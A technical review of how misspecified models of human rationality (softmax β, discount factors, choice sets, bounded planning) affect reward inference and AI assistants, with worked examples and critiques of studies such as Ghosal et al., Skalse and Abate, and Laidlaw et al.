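| 0.5 | 5 | 11 | 92% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 2 | 3.3 | 98% | 88% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 99.3% | 73% |

The assistant that assumes β = 5 helps after a single move and is wrong 27% of the time. It expects to earn 0.93 on average but loses 1.69. The assistant that assumes β = 0.1 is almost never wrong, but it watches 48 moves before helping, and by then the person may no longer need help. Only the assistant with the right β is correct as often as it expects to be.

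All five assistants would eventually become sure of the right goal if they kept watching. The wrong β is harmful here because it makes the assistant misjudge when it has seen enough.

### How a high β turns mistakes into certainty

Ghosal and colleagues, who proposed calibrating β on a known goal, also examined what happens when a robot skips that step. They give three propositions about β̂, the value the robot assumes:

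1. If the person always chooses perfectly, no reward function makes their choice more probable than the true one does, whatever β̂ is.
2. The robot becomes more confident as β̂ increases.
3. If the person picks an option worth d less than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most exp(−β̂d).

Overestimating the human's rationality is dangerous mostly because the robot misreads mistakes as evidence about the human's goal. In the two-goal example, a wrong move has a probability of 27% under the true goal if the robot assumes β = 1, but only 0.7% if it assumes β = 5. With β = 5, the robot therefore treats a single mistake almost as proof that the human has the other goal.

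The first proposition, which implies that a low β̂ is harmless with a perfect chooser, doesn't hold in general. Its proof leaves out the denominator of the softmax rule, which also depends on the reward function. Suppose someone picks a dish worth 1 to them from a menu of four. The other dishes are worth 0.9, 0 and 0 under goal 1, and 0.5 each under goal 2, so a perfect chooser picks the same dish either way. At β̂ = 1 this choice has a probability of 0.38 under goal 1 and 0.35 under goal 2, while at β̂ = 5 the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.80. If the person has goal 2, the choice is therefore slight evidence for the wrong goal at β̂ = 1.

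The second proposition also has exceptions. In the menu example, both probabilities approach 1 as β̂ grows, so the robot's belief returns to an even split. The proof compares the two ends of the scale and doesn't cover everything in between. In the two-goal example, though, confidence in the leading goal rises steadily with β̂.

### Default, fitted and true values

To measure the effect on behaviour, Ghosal and colleagues simulated people on a 10 by 10 grid with tiles of four colours, each with its own reward. The robot had to infer the rewards from five demonstrations, five comparisons or five stop commands. Regret was 0 if the robot then earned as much as it would have if it had known the true rewards, and 1 if it did no better than moving at random.

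One robot used a default of β = 1, another used a calibrated value, and a third was given the true value. When people's true β was well below 1, the calibrated robot had much lower regret than the default robot and did about as well as the robot given the true value. When the true β was above 1, using the default, which was then too low, hardly increased regret.

In this second case, the default robot inferred the rewards less accurately but behaved almost as well. Ghosal and colleagues explain this by noting that adding a constant to every reward can leave the best behaviour unchanged. Another likely reason is that the robot acts on the average of all the reward functions it still considers possible. With a low β̂ it rules out fewer of them, and averaging over more pulls the values towards zero without necessarily changing which colour ranks highest.

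The researchers then simulated people with systematic biases, whom no value of β describes exactly. Some were short-sighted, some cared mainly about the most intense moment of a journey, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about chance events. Calibrating β reduced regret for the first two groups but not for the optimists and pessimists. For people who were both short-sighted and focused on intense moments, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a calibrated β, and 0.05 with an exact model of their biases.

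Calibration failed in two ways. When people were extremely optimistic or pessimistic, no softmax model with any reward function came close to their behaviour. When they were extremely short-sighted, softmax fitted their behaviour well, but about equally well with every reward function, so the robot couldn't identify the right one. A designer who checks only how well the model predicts people's actions would miss the second failure.

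With short-sighted demonstrators, a default of 0.5 brought the robot closer to the calibrated one, while a default of 5 made it do worse than a default of 1.

### Asking the wrong question

When a robot can choose what feedback to request, β̂ affects both what it requests and how it interprets the reply. Comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are very noisy. A noisy demonstrator may do many different things, most of which have little to do with the goal. In a comparison, the robot can pick two options so that either answer gives it useful information about the goal.

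Ghosal and colleagues separated the two effects by correcting β̂ for one purpose at a time. In one simulation, people had a β of 0.1 when demonstrating, 1 when pressing stop and 10 when comparing, while the robot assumed 1 throughout. Using the right values was particularly important when the robot chose what to ask. Once it had asked for a comparison, its low β̂ made it trust a reliable answer too little, but this did little harm.

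In another simulation, the robot assumed a rationality of 10 for every type of feedback, but the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stop commands. This time, having the right values mattered more for interpreting feedback than for choosing which type to request. The robot mostly asked for demonstrations, which was sensible, but trusted them far too much.

The seven people in the calibration study gave similar results. The researchers had deliberately made demonstrating difficult, with a marker that moved six times a second and kept sliding in the same direction unless the player pressed a key. Comparisons had no time limit. Calibration significantly reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the robot chose its own questions (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

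Each person contributed five of the 35 trials. If the significance tests treated the trials as independent, the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. The study reasonably demonstrates that calibration helps when one kind of feedback is much less reliable than another, but the difficult controls guaranteed that difference in reliability.

### Is it safer to assume a value that is too low?

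Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't estimate β well that it is safer to underestimate it than overestimate it. Their simulations support this, but the simulated robots received a fixed amount of feedback, started with a uniform prior and never had to decide when to act. Changing any of these conditions can make a low estimate harmful.

Suppose that each move of watching loses 0.05 in the opening example. The assistant that assumes β = 0.5 then earns 0.40 on average, while the assistant with the correct value of 1 earns 0.23. Acting as soon as help breaks even is too early when waiting loses so little, and the low β̂ happens to compensate by making the assistant wait longer. But the assistant that assumes β = 0.1 loses 1.38.

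Underestimating β can also make an assistant that plans ahead act too soon. In the earlier planning example, right help earns 1, wrong help loses 1 and each move watched loses 0.1. An assistant that assumes β = 0.1 decides that watching isn't worthwhile and helps at once, which earns 0 on average if the true β is 1. Overestimating β does less damage here, since an assistant that assumes β = 5 watches one move and earns 0.36 on average, compared with 0.43 for one that assumes the right value.

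A strong prior creates another problem. Suppose the assistant starts out 90% sure that the person wants B, but they want A. If it assumes β = 1, it changes its mind when A has a lead of three moves. If it assumes β = 0.1, it needs a lead of 22 moves, and it would seem to the person to be ignoring them.

A low β̂ can also lead to worse questions. Suppose the person has a β of 1 when moving and 5 when answering a question, and the options differ in value by 1 in both cases. An assistant that assumes a β of 0.5 for answers will prefer to watch a move, and will identify the goal correctly 73% of the time instead of 99.3%. In the off-switch game, an assistant that underestimates the person's reliability likewise asks too rarely and doesn't find out that it was wrong.

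The advice therefore seems sound for modest underestimates of the human's rationality when delay does little harm, no goal is strongly favoured in advance, and someone else decides what feedback the assistant gets.

### Which errors disappear with unlimited data

With enough observations, some errors in the human model stop mattering. Skalse and Abate (2022) identify these errors in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a learner that knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each state, and that finds a reward function which reproduces this behaviour perfectly under its assumed human model. They then check whether this reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, or at least makes the same policies optimal.

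The table gives their results for a learner that assumes softmax over actions. "Yes" means that the agreement is guaranteed.

| How the real person differs from the assumed model | Same best policies? | Same ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| A different β | Yes | Yes |
| A β that varies from state to state | Yes | No |
| Any other pattern in which every action is possible and the best is the most likely | Yes | No |
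| A different discount factor | No | No |
| Different beliefs about what actions lead to | No | No |

A wrong β does no harm because the learner can rescale the rewards to compensate, like the assistant in the obedience game that used the most probable weights.

A model of perfect choice isn't robust to any error, which is another argument for softmax. The soft Bellman version falls between the two, because its ranking holds when its β is wrong but not under any other kind of error.

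The result for β depends on the learner being free to rescale. Suppose that an assistant considers only two goals. Goal 1 values tea at 2, coffee at 1 and water at 0, while goal 2 values them at 3, 0 and 0.1. The person has goal 1 and β = 1, so they choose tea 67% of the time, coffee 24% and water 9%. An assistant that assumes β = 0.5 compares this with the following predictions:

| | Tea | Coffee | Water |
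|---|---|---|---|
| Actual choices | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Goal 1, assumed β = 0.5 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| Goal 2, assumed β = 0.5 | 69% | 15% | 16% |

Neither goal fits exactly, but goal 2 makes the choices slightly more probable on average. As the evidence builds up, the assistant becomes certain of goal 2, and when the tea runs out it brings water. With β̂ = 1 it would have settled on goal 1. It would also have got the ranking right with β̂ = 0.5 if it could have doubled the values in goal 1. A designer who fixes the size of the rewards to make β meaningful, as several of the methods described earlier do, therefore gives up the guarantee. Here a low β̂ also causes a permanent mistake instead of a delay.

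### Why a wrong discount factor is worse

It may seem surprising that a wrong discount factor is more serious than a wrong β, since nobody knows exactly how much a person discounts the future. The problem arises because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state, and add the following to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is called potential shaping. It doesn't change the behaviour of someone with discount factor γ, because the loss on leaving a state cancels the gain on entering it. An assistant that assumes γ = 0.90 therefore has no evidence against a reward function in which Φ is 1,000 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. If the true discount factor is 0.91, the gain and loss no longer cancel, and the addition amounts to a penalty of 10 for every step that ends in the kitchen.

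*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee nearly correct results, contrary to what Skalse and Abate expected in their earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The 2024 paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. However small the error in the discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions, the distance isn't guaranteed to be below 0.5. The paper also confirms that a wrong β still leaves the distance at 0.

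These are worst cases. The assistant doesn't have to choose a reward function with an enormous hidden term for the kitchen, and an assistant that prefers simple explanations probably wouldn't. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions could avoid some of the failures. For instance, if only one transition in the environment earns a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. The designer would then need to be sure that the remaining reward functions include the true one.

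### Small errors that reverse a preference

In the same paper, Skalse and Abate consider a person whose choice probabilities differ slightly from the assumed model in some unknown way. They prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including softmax, can guarantee that such a small difference leads to only a small error in the inferred reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the same conclusion for perfect choice, softmax over actions and soft Bellman, the three standard models.

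For example, when β = 1 and the only options are A and B, someone who values A at 0.01 more than B chooses A 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. If the model's predicted probability is off by half a percentage point, the assistant can infer the opposite of what the person wants.

How much the wrong assumption matters depends on why the person chooses almost at random. If they hardly care about the outcome, the assistant's mistake does them almost no harm. If they care a great deal but have a very low β, their choices look the same, but the mistake is serious. Skalse and Abate's distance doesn't distinguish between these cases because it doesn't depend on the size of the rewards.

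*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) is more hopeful, though it also starts with a worst case. It shows that when actions can vary continuously, any set of observations allows for a hypothetical person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model, yet whose inferred goal is far from the true one.

In their example, a person picks a point between 0 and 1, and θ determines which end they prefer. The assistant sees one choice, at the very top of the range, and infers that θ is close to 1, when it is actually close to 0. People with this goal usually choose lower points but have an odd attraction to one tiny stretch at the top. The stretch is so narrow that they rarely choose from it, so the assumed model is nearly right about them, and an assistant would rarely see the choice that misleads it.

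### When a better human model gives a better goal

To rule out such cases, Hong and colleagues assume that the model is strongly log-concave. As the assumed goal changes, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. An action can then become more likely and later less likely as θ increases, but it can't become likely again after that. With this condition, they prove that:

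expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × model error

The model error is the KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the ones the model predicts for the true goal, averaged over the states the person visits.

With plenty of data, the curvature means the inferred goal fits the data better than the true goal by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. No goal can fit better than the person's real choice probabilities, and the true goal fits worse than they do by exactly the model error. So c/2 times the squared distance is at most the model error.

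For two options, the curvature of a softmax model is β̂² × p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the better option. When the options differ in value by about 1, the curvature is 0.20 at β̂ = 1 and 0.0025 at β̂ = 0.1. The bound is therefore about 80 times looser at β̂ = 0.1, where the assistant assumes the person is very erratic.

The condition can fail in ordinary settings. In one of their examples, on a 3 by 3 grid, moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

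Hong and colleagues prove that when the assistant assumes the wrong discount factor, the model error grows at most in proportion to the error in the factor, but the constant of proportionality can be huge. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, their formula allows a KL divergence of up to 500. For comparison, the divergence is only 1.6 when someone always takes the same one of five actions and the model assumes they choose at random. The bound is so loose that it gives almost no information about how large the error will be in practice.

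In experiments on simulated grids, the person underestimated the risk of slipping or was too short-sighted. In a spacecraft-landing game, the player misjudged the thrusters or was still learning to play. In every case, small errors in the model of the human led to small errors in the inferred goal.

Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. When the researchers gradually moved the assistant's model from near-perfect play towards this imitation, its estimate of the landing pad's position became steadily more accurate. They saw no sign of a small model error causing a large mistake. But they tested only one path from a bad model to a good one, and their assistant had only one number to infer, whereas one that must infer many preferences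 has more ways to go wrong.

### Reconciling the results

The two groups disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a person values A at 1 more than B and has β = 1. With unlimited data, an assistant that assumes β = 0.5 infers a difference of 2, and one that assumes β = 0.1 infers a difference of 10. Skalse and Abate count neither as an error, because A still ranks above B. Hong and colleagues count both as errors, and the second error is very large. Skalse and Abate object to this kind of measure because two reward functions can be numerically far apart but equivalent, or close together but opposed. Their objection is good if the assistant only has to rank options, but weaker if it must weigh the person's preference against something with a fixed value, such as the time it would take to ask them.

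Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one goal fits the data best, which excludes the hidden kitchen term, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and point out that in most real problems the best fit isn't unique.

Neither theory covers an assistant that helps after one move. Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data, and Hong and colleagues define the true goal as the one that best fits the observations under the correct model, which leaves out chance error in a small sample. When there are few observations, β̂ determines how strongly the assistant reacts to that error. As observations accumulate, the error averages out, and a wrong β̂ matters only if the assistant can't rescale the rewards to compensate. The simulations by Ghosal and colleagues used five pieces of feedback and rewards of fixed size, so the error didn't average out and the assistant couldn't rescale the rewards.

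### Options the person never considered

The softmax formula also needs a list of the options the person was choosing from, and an error in this list can be worse than an error in β. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging.

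The size of the robot's error depends on the β it assumes. Since the shopper saw only one packet, the purchase carries no information about their taste. If the two packets differ in value by 1, a robot that assumes β = 1 treats the purchase as 2.7-to-1 evidence that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, and a robot that assumes β = 5 treats it as 148-to-1 evidence.

Freedman and colleagues simulated demonstrations on grids containing lava, with 24 pairs of lists for each kind of mismatch. Regret here is the reward the robot loses compared with a robot that knows the person's real options. A negative value means the mistake happened to help.

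| Does the person's list include the best option? | Robot's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some options missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.23 |
| No | Some options missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The median was 0 in every row, so most mismatches didn't change the robot's behaviour. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases. In one of them, every route the person could demonstrate was long and crossed lava, and they chose the least bad one. The robot's list contained this route and several shorter ones with less lava. It concluded that the person wanted a long walk through lava, when they wanted the opposite. The robot makes this mistake when the person's choice is the worst option on its list.

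The first two rows mirror each other because, if the person would choose the same option from either list, swapping the lists turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if each mismatch is as likely as its mirror image. A list that is too short still makes the robot overconfident, and one that is too long makes it underconfident.

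They suggest giving the robot a long list, since this makes the worst case less likely. A long list wouldn't help with the peanuts, where the robot's list is already too long. In another of their tests, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered routes that didn't. This one difference led to a regret of 0.67.

### When mistakes reveal more than perfect choices

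Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that human error can also make the assistant's task easier if the assistant knows what kind of error to expect.

Someone who always chooses perfectly will pick tea over coffee every time, whether they value tea at 1 more or 3 more. Someone who follows a softmax model with β = 1 will pick tea 73% of the time if they value it at 1 more and 95% of the time if they value it at 3 more, so an assistant that knows their β can learn how strong the preference is from how often they pick tea. Chan and colleagues prove that softmax behaviour can be more informative than perfect choice by an arbitrarily large factor.

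Systematic biases can also reveal what a person wants. In one driving example, a driver who plans well merges and stays in lane whether or not they like to go fast. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't.

Chan and colleagues tested seven kinds of bias, as well as softmax noise, in small random environments with 64 possible goals. For every kind of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses, the assistant inferred the person's goal better at some strength of the bias than when the person chose perfectly. The advantage grew with the number of actions the assistant saw. All the people were simulated, and the assistant knew the exact form and strength of each bias, which no real assistant would.

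When the assistant treated a biased person as a softmax chooser, it sometimes had a worse log loss than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gives to the true goal, so it heavily penalises confident mistakes.

A wrong β can do this even without bias. The table shows the average log loss after one move in the two-goal example, where the true β is 1.

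| What the assistant does | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| Ignores the move | 0.69 |
| Assumes β = 0.1 | 0.67 |
| Assumes β = 1 | 0.58 |
| Assumes β = 5 | 1.35 |

If the assistant assumes any β above about 2.2, it does worse than if it ignored the person. Assuming too low a β wastes information but never does worse than the prior here. This is perhaps the best argument for erring low when the assistant only has to state its belief.

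An assistant can benefit from modeling a person's bias even if the model is imperfect. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, an assistant that knew what kind of bias the person had but was wrong about its strength could do better than one that treated the person as a softmax chooser.

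## Do people's mistakes look like softmax noise, and do other models make better assistants?

In most of the experiments on wrong human models, the researchers chose how the simulated people would make mistakes. Testing whether softmax describes real mistakes requires giving people a known goal, recording what they do and comparing it with the rule's predictions. Laidlaw and colleagues did this in their Minecraft game, in which the person sees a transparent blueprint of the house and the assistant doesn't. They also trained assistants with several different human models, so their results concern how well the assistants help as well as how well the models predict people.

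### Learning to guess a house

An assistant can't compute a softmax likelihood for each of 10^400 houses. AssistanceZero, the method that Laidlaw and colleagues developed, has the assistant learn from practice games with a simulated person. A neural network reads the game so far and produces four outputs:

- the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next
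- the probability of each action the assistant might take
- the reward to expect from now on

The assistant searches through simulated futures before it acts. It draws the person's moves from the network's predictions and scores each block by how likely it is to belong in the house. After each batch of games, training brings the network's outputs closer to what the search recommended and to what happened in the games.

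The human model affects the assistant only through these practice games, where the network learns which behaviour goes with which house. If the simulated person behaves unrealistically, the assistant learns to misread real people, much as it would with a wrong β.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did much worse than AssistanceZero. It had to learn both what the house looked like and how to help build it from the score alone. Most blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. Paired with an imitation of a human player, the best PPO version built 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27% and reduced the player's building actions from 200 to 158.

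### Eight models of a Minecraft player

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 games. In half of the games the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. The researchers then compared eight human models of four kinds:

- *Approximate softmax* is a player trained by PPO with a bonus for varied behaviour, which approximates the soft Bellman version of the rule.
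- *Near-optimal play* comes from AlphaZero, a method that combines search with a neural network.
- *Imitation* predicts the next action from the recordings. There are three versions, which use the solo games, the games with a helper, or both.
- *Imitation plus search*, known as piKL, starts from the imitation model's probabilities and searches for actions that earn more. It also has three versions.

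The table gives the results for people building alone. For the last two kinds, it shows the version that uses all the recordings.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate softmax | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Near-optimal play | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation plus search | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 42% | 95% |

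Cross-entropy is the model's average log loss in predicting the person's next action, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a value of 1.89 means the model typically gave the person's actual action a probability of 15%, and 12.23 means about 1 in 200,000. The game has more than 20,000 possible actions, so a model that gave them all equal probability would score about 10. The approximate softmax model did worse than that because it often gave very high probability to actions the person didn't take.

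### Was the softmax model a fair test?

The comparison doesn't show how well softmax can predict people, because Laidlaw and colleagues don't report fitting its noise level to human data. They set the bonus for varied behaviour at 0.03 per unit of entropy. This bonus is 1/β in the soft Bellman formula, so β would be about 33 in a game where a correct block earns 1 point, although PPO only approximates the formula. A person with such a high β would hardly ever make a mistake. Since random choice (β = 0) would score about 10, some lower β must predict people better than the one they tested.

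One setting in piKL determines how closely it follows the imitation model. Three values were compared with the recordings of people, and the middle one was chosen because, with it, piKL predicted people's actions fairly well and finished houses at about the same speed as people.

Even a well-fitted β might not have closed the gap. If ten sensible actions are each worth 1 more than each of a thousand useless ones, softmax at β = 1 gives the ten a combined probability of only 2.6%, with the rest spread over the useless actions. Raising β solves this, but softmax still can't favor one equally valuable action over another. If a hundred correct blocks are within reach and equally valuable, it can't give any of them more than 1%, so its cross-entropy on those moves is at least 4.6. A real player may well continue the row they have started, and an imitation model can learn that pattern.

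The recordings support this. The imitation model's cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.13 when the researchers removed its memory of earlier moves, and to 2.40 when they instead removed the player's previous action from its input. Neither change should matter under softmax, where action probabilities depend only on the current state and the goal. Memory may help partly by revealing how skilled the player is, but a single β for everyone leaves out differences in skill too.

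The success of piKL is compatible with some versions of softmax. Its search approximately maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the imitation model. This is close to the derivation of softmax that includes a penalty for thinking, except that piKL learns its default policy from people instead of treating every action as equally likely.

### Which human model trains the best assistant?

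The imitation model predicts the next action slightly better than piKL but finishes houses much more slowly than people do. Its small errors accumulate and lead it into situations unlike any in the recordings. An assistant trained with it adapts to someone less competent than a real player. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also compared the human models by the assistants trained with them.

They trained one assistant with each of the eight models, then tested each assistant with all eight, for 100 games per pair. The assistants trained with piKL seemed to do best, in how much of the house they and the simulated person finished and in how few actions the person needed. Those trained with approximate softmax or near-optimal play did worst.

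Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that modelling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational is a problem. The result supports this for the softmax model they used, but six of the eight simulated people in the tests came from the same 18 recordings, which favours assistants that had practised with a model based on them. An assistant also has little chance to learn how to help a slower builder if it practises with someone who finishes almost the whole house in five minutes.

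The researchers then tested the piKL-trained assistant with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were done in random order: alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. Participants didn't know which helper they had.

| Helper | Average rating for helpfulness, out of 5 |
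|---|---|
| Assistant trained to imitate a human helper | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero with piKL | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

People needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would break the rest. The imitation assistant was a weak baseline because only nine of the recorded games included a human helper for it to learn from.

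The study shows that an assistant based on a realistic human model can help real people. It doesn't compare human models, because no participant played with an assistant trained with a softmax model.

### Mistakes that repeat

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, argue that people repeat their mistakes too consistently for the errors to be independent, as the softmax rule assumes. Their example is someone who walks to work by route A every day, although route B is shorter. After four days, a softmax model given the person's destination still predicts route B for the fifth day.

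Their model applies the exponential to whole policies instead of separate choices:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here π is a policy and J(π) is the expected total reward from following it. The person in effect draws one policy and keeps it, so each action is evidence about later ones. The assistant updates its beliefs about the policy by Bayes' rule.

In a simplified version of the example, there are only two kinds of commuter. One takes route A on 90% of days and the other takes route B on 90% of days. If the route B policy's total value is higher by 1 and β = 1, the model's prior probability that the person has the route A habit is 27%.

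| Days on which the person has taken route A | Predicted chance of route A tomorrow |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 4 | 90% |

A softmax model that began at 32% would remain there, however many times the person took route A.

In a real task there are too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes a string of 1,000 random numbers along with the state, so that each string produces a different policy. Training rewards the network for producing varied policies that earn high reward. To predict a real person's actions, they sample 50,000 of these policies, simulate a game with each, and train a second network to predict the next action from the earlier ones. The method doesn't require recordings of people, provided the reward is known.

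They tested the model on recordings of roughly three-minute games of Overcooked, in which two players cook and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. In all three kitchens, softmax predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as an imitation model trained on other people's games. Its predictions were better when they configured it for consistent people than for more random ones.

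As in Minecraft, the researchers didn't fit the softmax model's β to people. They used β = 10 for both models because lower values produced players that earned almost nothing. Much of the softmax model's poor score also comes from idle time steps. The player did nothing in most of the recorded steps, so a model can score well just by predicting inaction. A control model that ignored the reward did about as well as the new model until the researchers removed the idle steps. After that, the control model did badly and softmax improved, but softmax still scored worse than both the new model and imitation. The evidence that people repeat their mistakes therefore holds up without the idle steps, although softmax then does better than random.

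Laidlaw and Dragan also trained partners for the game. In all three kitchens, the partners based on the new model earned more than those based on softmax and came close to those trained with an imitation model. All the partners played with a simulated person, built by imitating a separate set of recordings. The researchers cite earlier evidence that results with such simulated people correlate well with results with real people.

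It is less clear why the new partners were better. Partners that remembered a person's earlier actions did about as well as partners that didn't, although they should have done better if the advantage came from adapting to each person's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with memory may be harder to train. Another possibility is that training with many different policies makes a partner more robust, even if it never identifies which one it is facing.

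The partners also knew the goal from the start, since every game was about delivering soup. The paper says a better predictor should also be better at inferring unknown goals, but it leaves this to future work.

### Caution about risk

Under softmax with any positive β, the best action is always the most likely one. This prediction can fail when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose someone can build a stable tower of cups for 4 points, or an unstable one that earns 10 points if it stands but falls half the time. The unstable tower is worth 5 points on average, so softmax with β = 1 predicts that 73% of people will build it. Lowering β can bring this down towards 50% but no lower.

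A model of risk can adjust how much the outcomes are worth to people, and so predict that most of them will build the stable tower. If a gain is worth its square root, for instance, the stable tower is worth 2 and the unstable one 1.6. The model can still apply softmax to these adjusted values, and at β = 1 it predicts that 60% of people would build the stable tower.

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) tested a model of this kind on a task in which a person and a robot stacked cups together. In an online study, participants overwhelmingly preferred the stable tower, which had a guaranteed reward, although the unstable one was worth more on average. The researchers used the logarithm of the KL divergence to measure how far each model's predictions were from people's choices, with lower scores being better. The risk-aware model scored −8.7 and the softmax model −1.3. If the logarithms are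 natural, these scores correspond to divergences of about 0.0002 and 0.27.

The difference also affected how the robot behaved. In an example from the study, the robot with the softmax model predicted that the person would build the unstable tower, so it got in the way and had to replan, which delayed them both. The risk-aware robot predicted the stable tower and adjusted its actions to match.

Preferring the stable tower isn't obviously a mistake, though. Someone may dislike seeing a tower fall, or care more about getting some points than about their average score. An assistant can predict the choice correctly without determining whether it is a mistake, but it must determine that before deciding whether to talk the person out of it.

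### Wrong beliefs about the world

People can also choose sensibly but misunderstand what their actions do. In the spacecraft-landing game described earlier, players often failed to allow for gravity. One way to represent this is to keep the softmax rule and compute its Q-values from the world as the person believes it to be:

π_H(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q_believed(s, a; θ))

Suppose the person in the two-goal example moves by pressing one of two buttons, but has mixed up which button leads to which goal. They want A and have β = 3, so they press the wrong button 95% of the time. An assistant that assumes they know the buttons will be 95% sure after one such move that they want B, and each further move will make it more certain. A higher β makes the inference worse, because the person carries out the wrong plan more reliably.

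A person would soon notice that the buttons were reversed, but might misjudge gravity for a whole game. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) addresses how to infer mistaken beliefs like this from behaviour. An assistant that inferred the belief could carry out the move the person intended or tell them about the mistake, while one that treated the same moves as noise could infer only that the person was unreliable.

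A person's beliefs can also be wrong because they misinterpret what they see. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) model how someone turns observations into beliefs separately from how they turn beliefs into actions, and allow for errors in both. A doctor who prescribes the wrong drug may have made a sensible choice based on a wrong diagnosis, or diagnosed the patient correctly and then chosen badly. An assistant should question the diagnosis in the first case and the prescription in the second. Jarrett and colleagues aim to describe people's decisions in terms others can interpret, such as how optimistic their beliefs are, rather than to build an assistant, but an assistant could use the description.

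### Plans that stop too soon

The softmax rule treats people as if they knew how good every action is, but they may not have worked it out. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* models someone who looks ahead for a while, acts on the best partial plan they've found, and then plans again.

The model works as follows:

1. The person draws a search budget at random, which limits how many possible situations they consider. Medium budgets are the most common.
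2. They search for a plan, and are more likely to explore situations that seem close to the goal and took little effort to reach.
3. When the budget runs out, they carry out the plan as far as it goes.
4. At the end of the plan, or if something unexpected happens, they draw a new budget and continue.

Step 2 uses a softmax rule, so there is still noise in which possibilities the person considers, but once they have a plan, they follow it.

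This matters most when a mistake can't be undone. Suppose someone wants a gem worth 10 and uses their only key on a door that brings them closer to it, without noticing a second locked door behind the first. The gem is now out of reach. Under softmax with β = 1, a person who wanted the gem would be about 22,000 times less likely to make this move than the right one, so the assistant would practically rule out the gem as their goal. Under the limited-planning model, the move is an ordinary oversight, so the assistant can still infer that the person wants the gem and could bring them another key.

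The assistant tracks many hypotheses at once, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it or meets a situation the plan doesn't cover, and it drops hypotheses that no longer fit. Unlike ordinary inverse planning, it therefore doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance. In experiments that tested only inference and not whether the assistant could help, the method inferred goals more accurately than Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, often with far less computation.

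*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) makes a similar argument with two mazes. Someone who prefers an orange star to a blue one goes to the orange star when the route to it is easy to find. In a maze where that route is equally long but harder to find, they go to the blue star. A softmax model with fixed rewards and a fixed β can't explain the change, because neither star's value has changed.

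Their model replaces β with a budget for how long the person thinks. Because the observer doesn't know the budget, the model averages over the possibilities:

P(action) = Σ P(budget) × P(action given that budget)

Restarting the search for each budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use search methods that can stop at any point and still give an answer. A 20-step search also produces the answer for every shorter search, so computing the whole sum takes no longer than computing its last term.

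In a test with five simulated people who looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead, the model predicted 44% of moves correctly, compared with 20% for softmax. It also recovered each person's budget almost perfectly, whereas softmax gave all five about the same β. But the data came from the model itself, so it was bound to have an advantage. Random guesses among the four possible directions should be right about 25% of the time, more often than softmax was, which suggests that the softmax model was a poor baseline.

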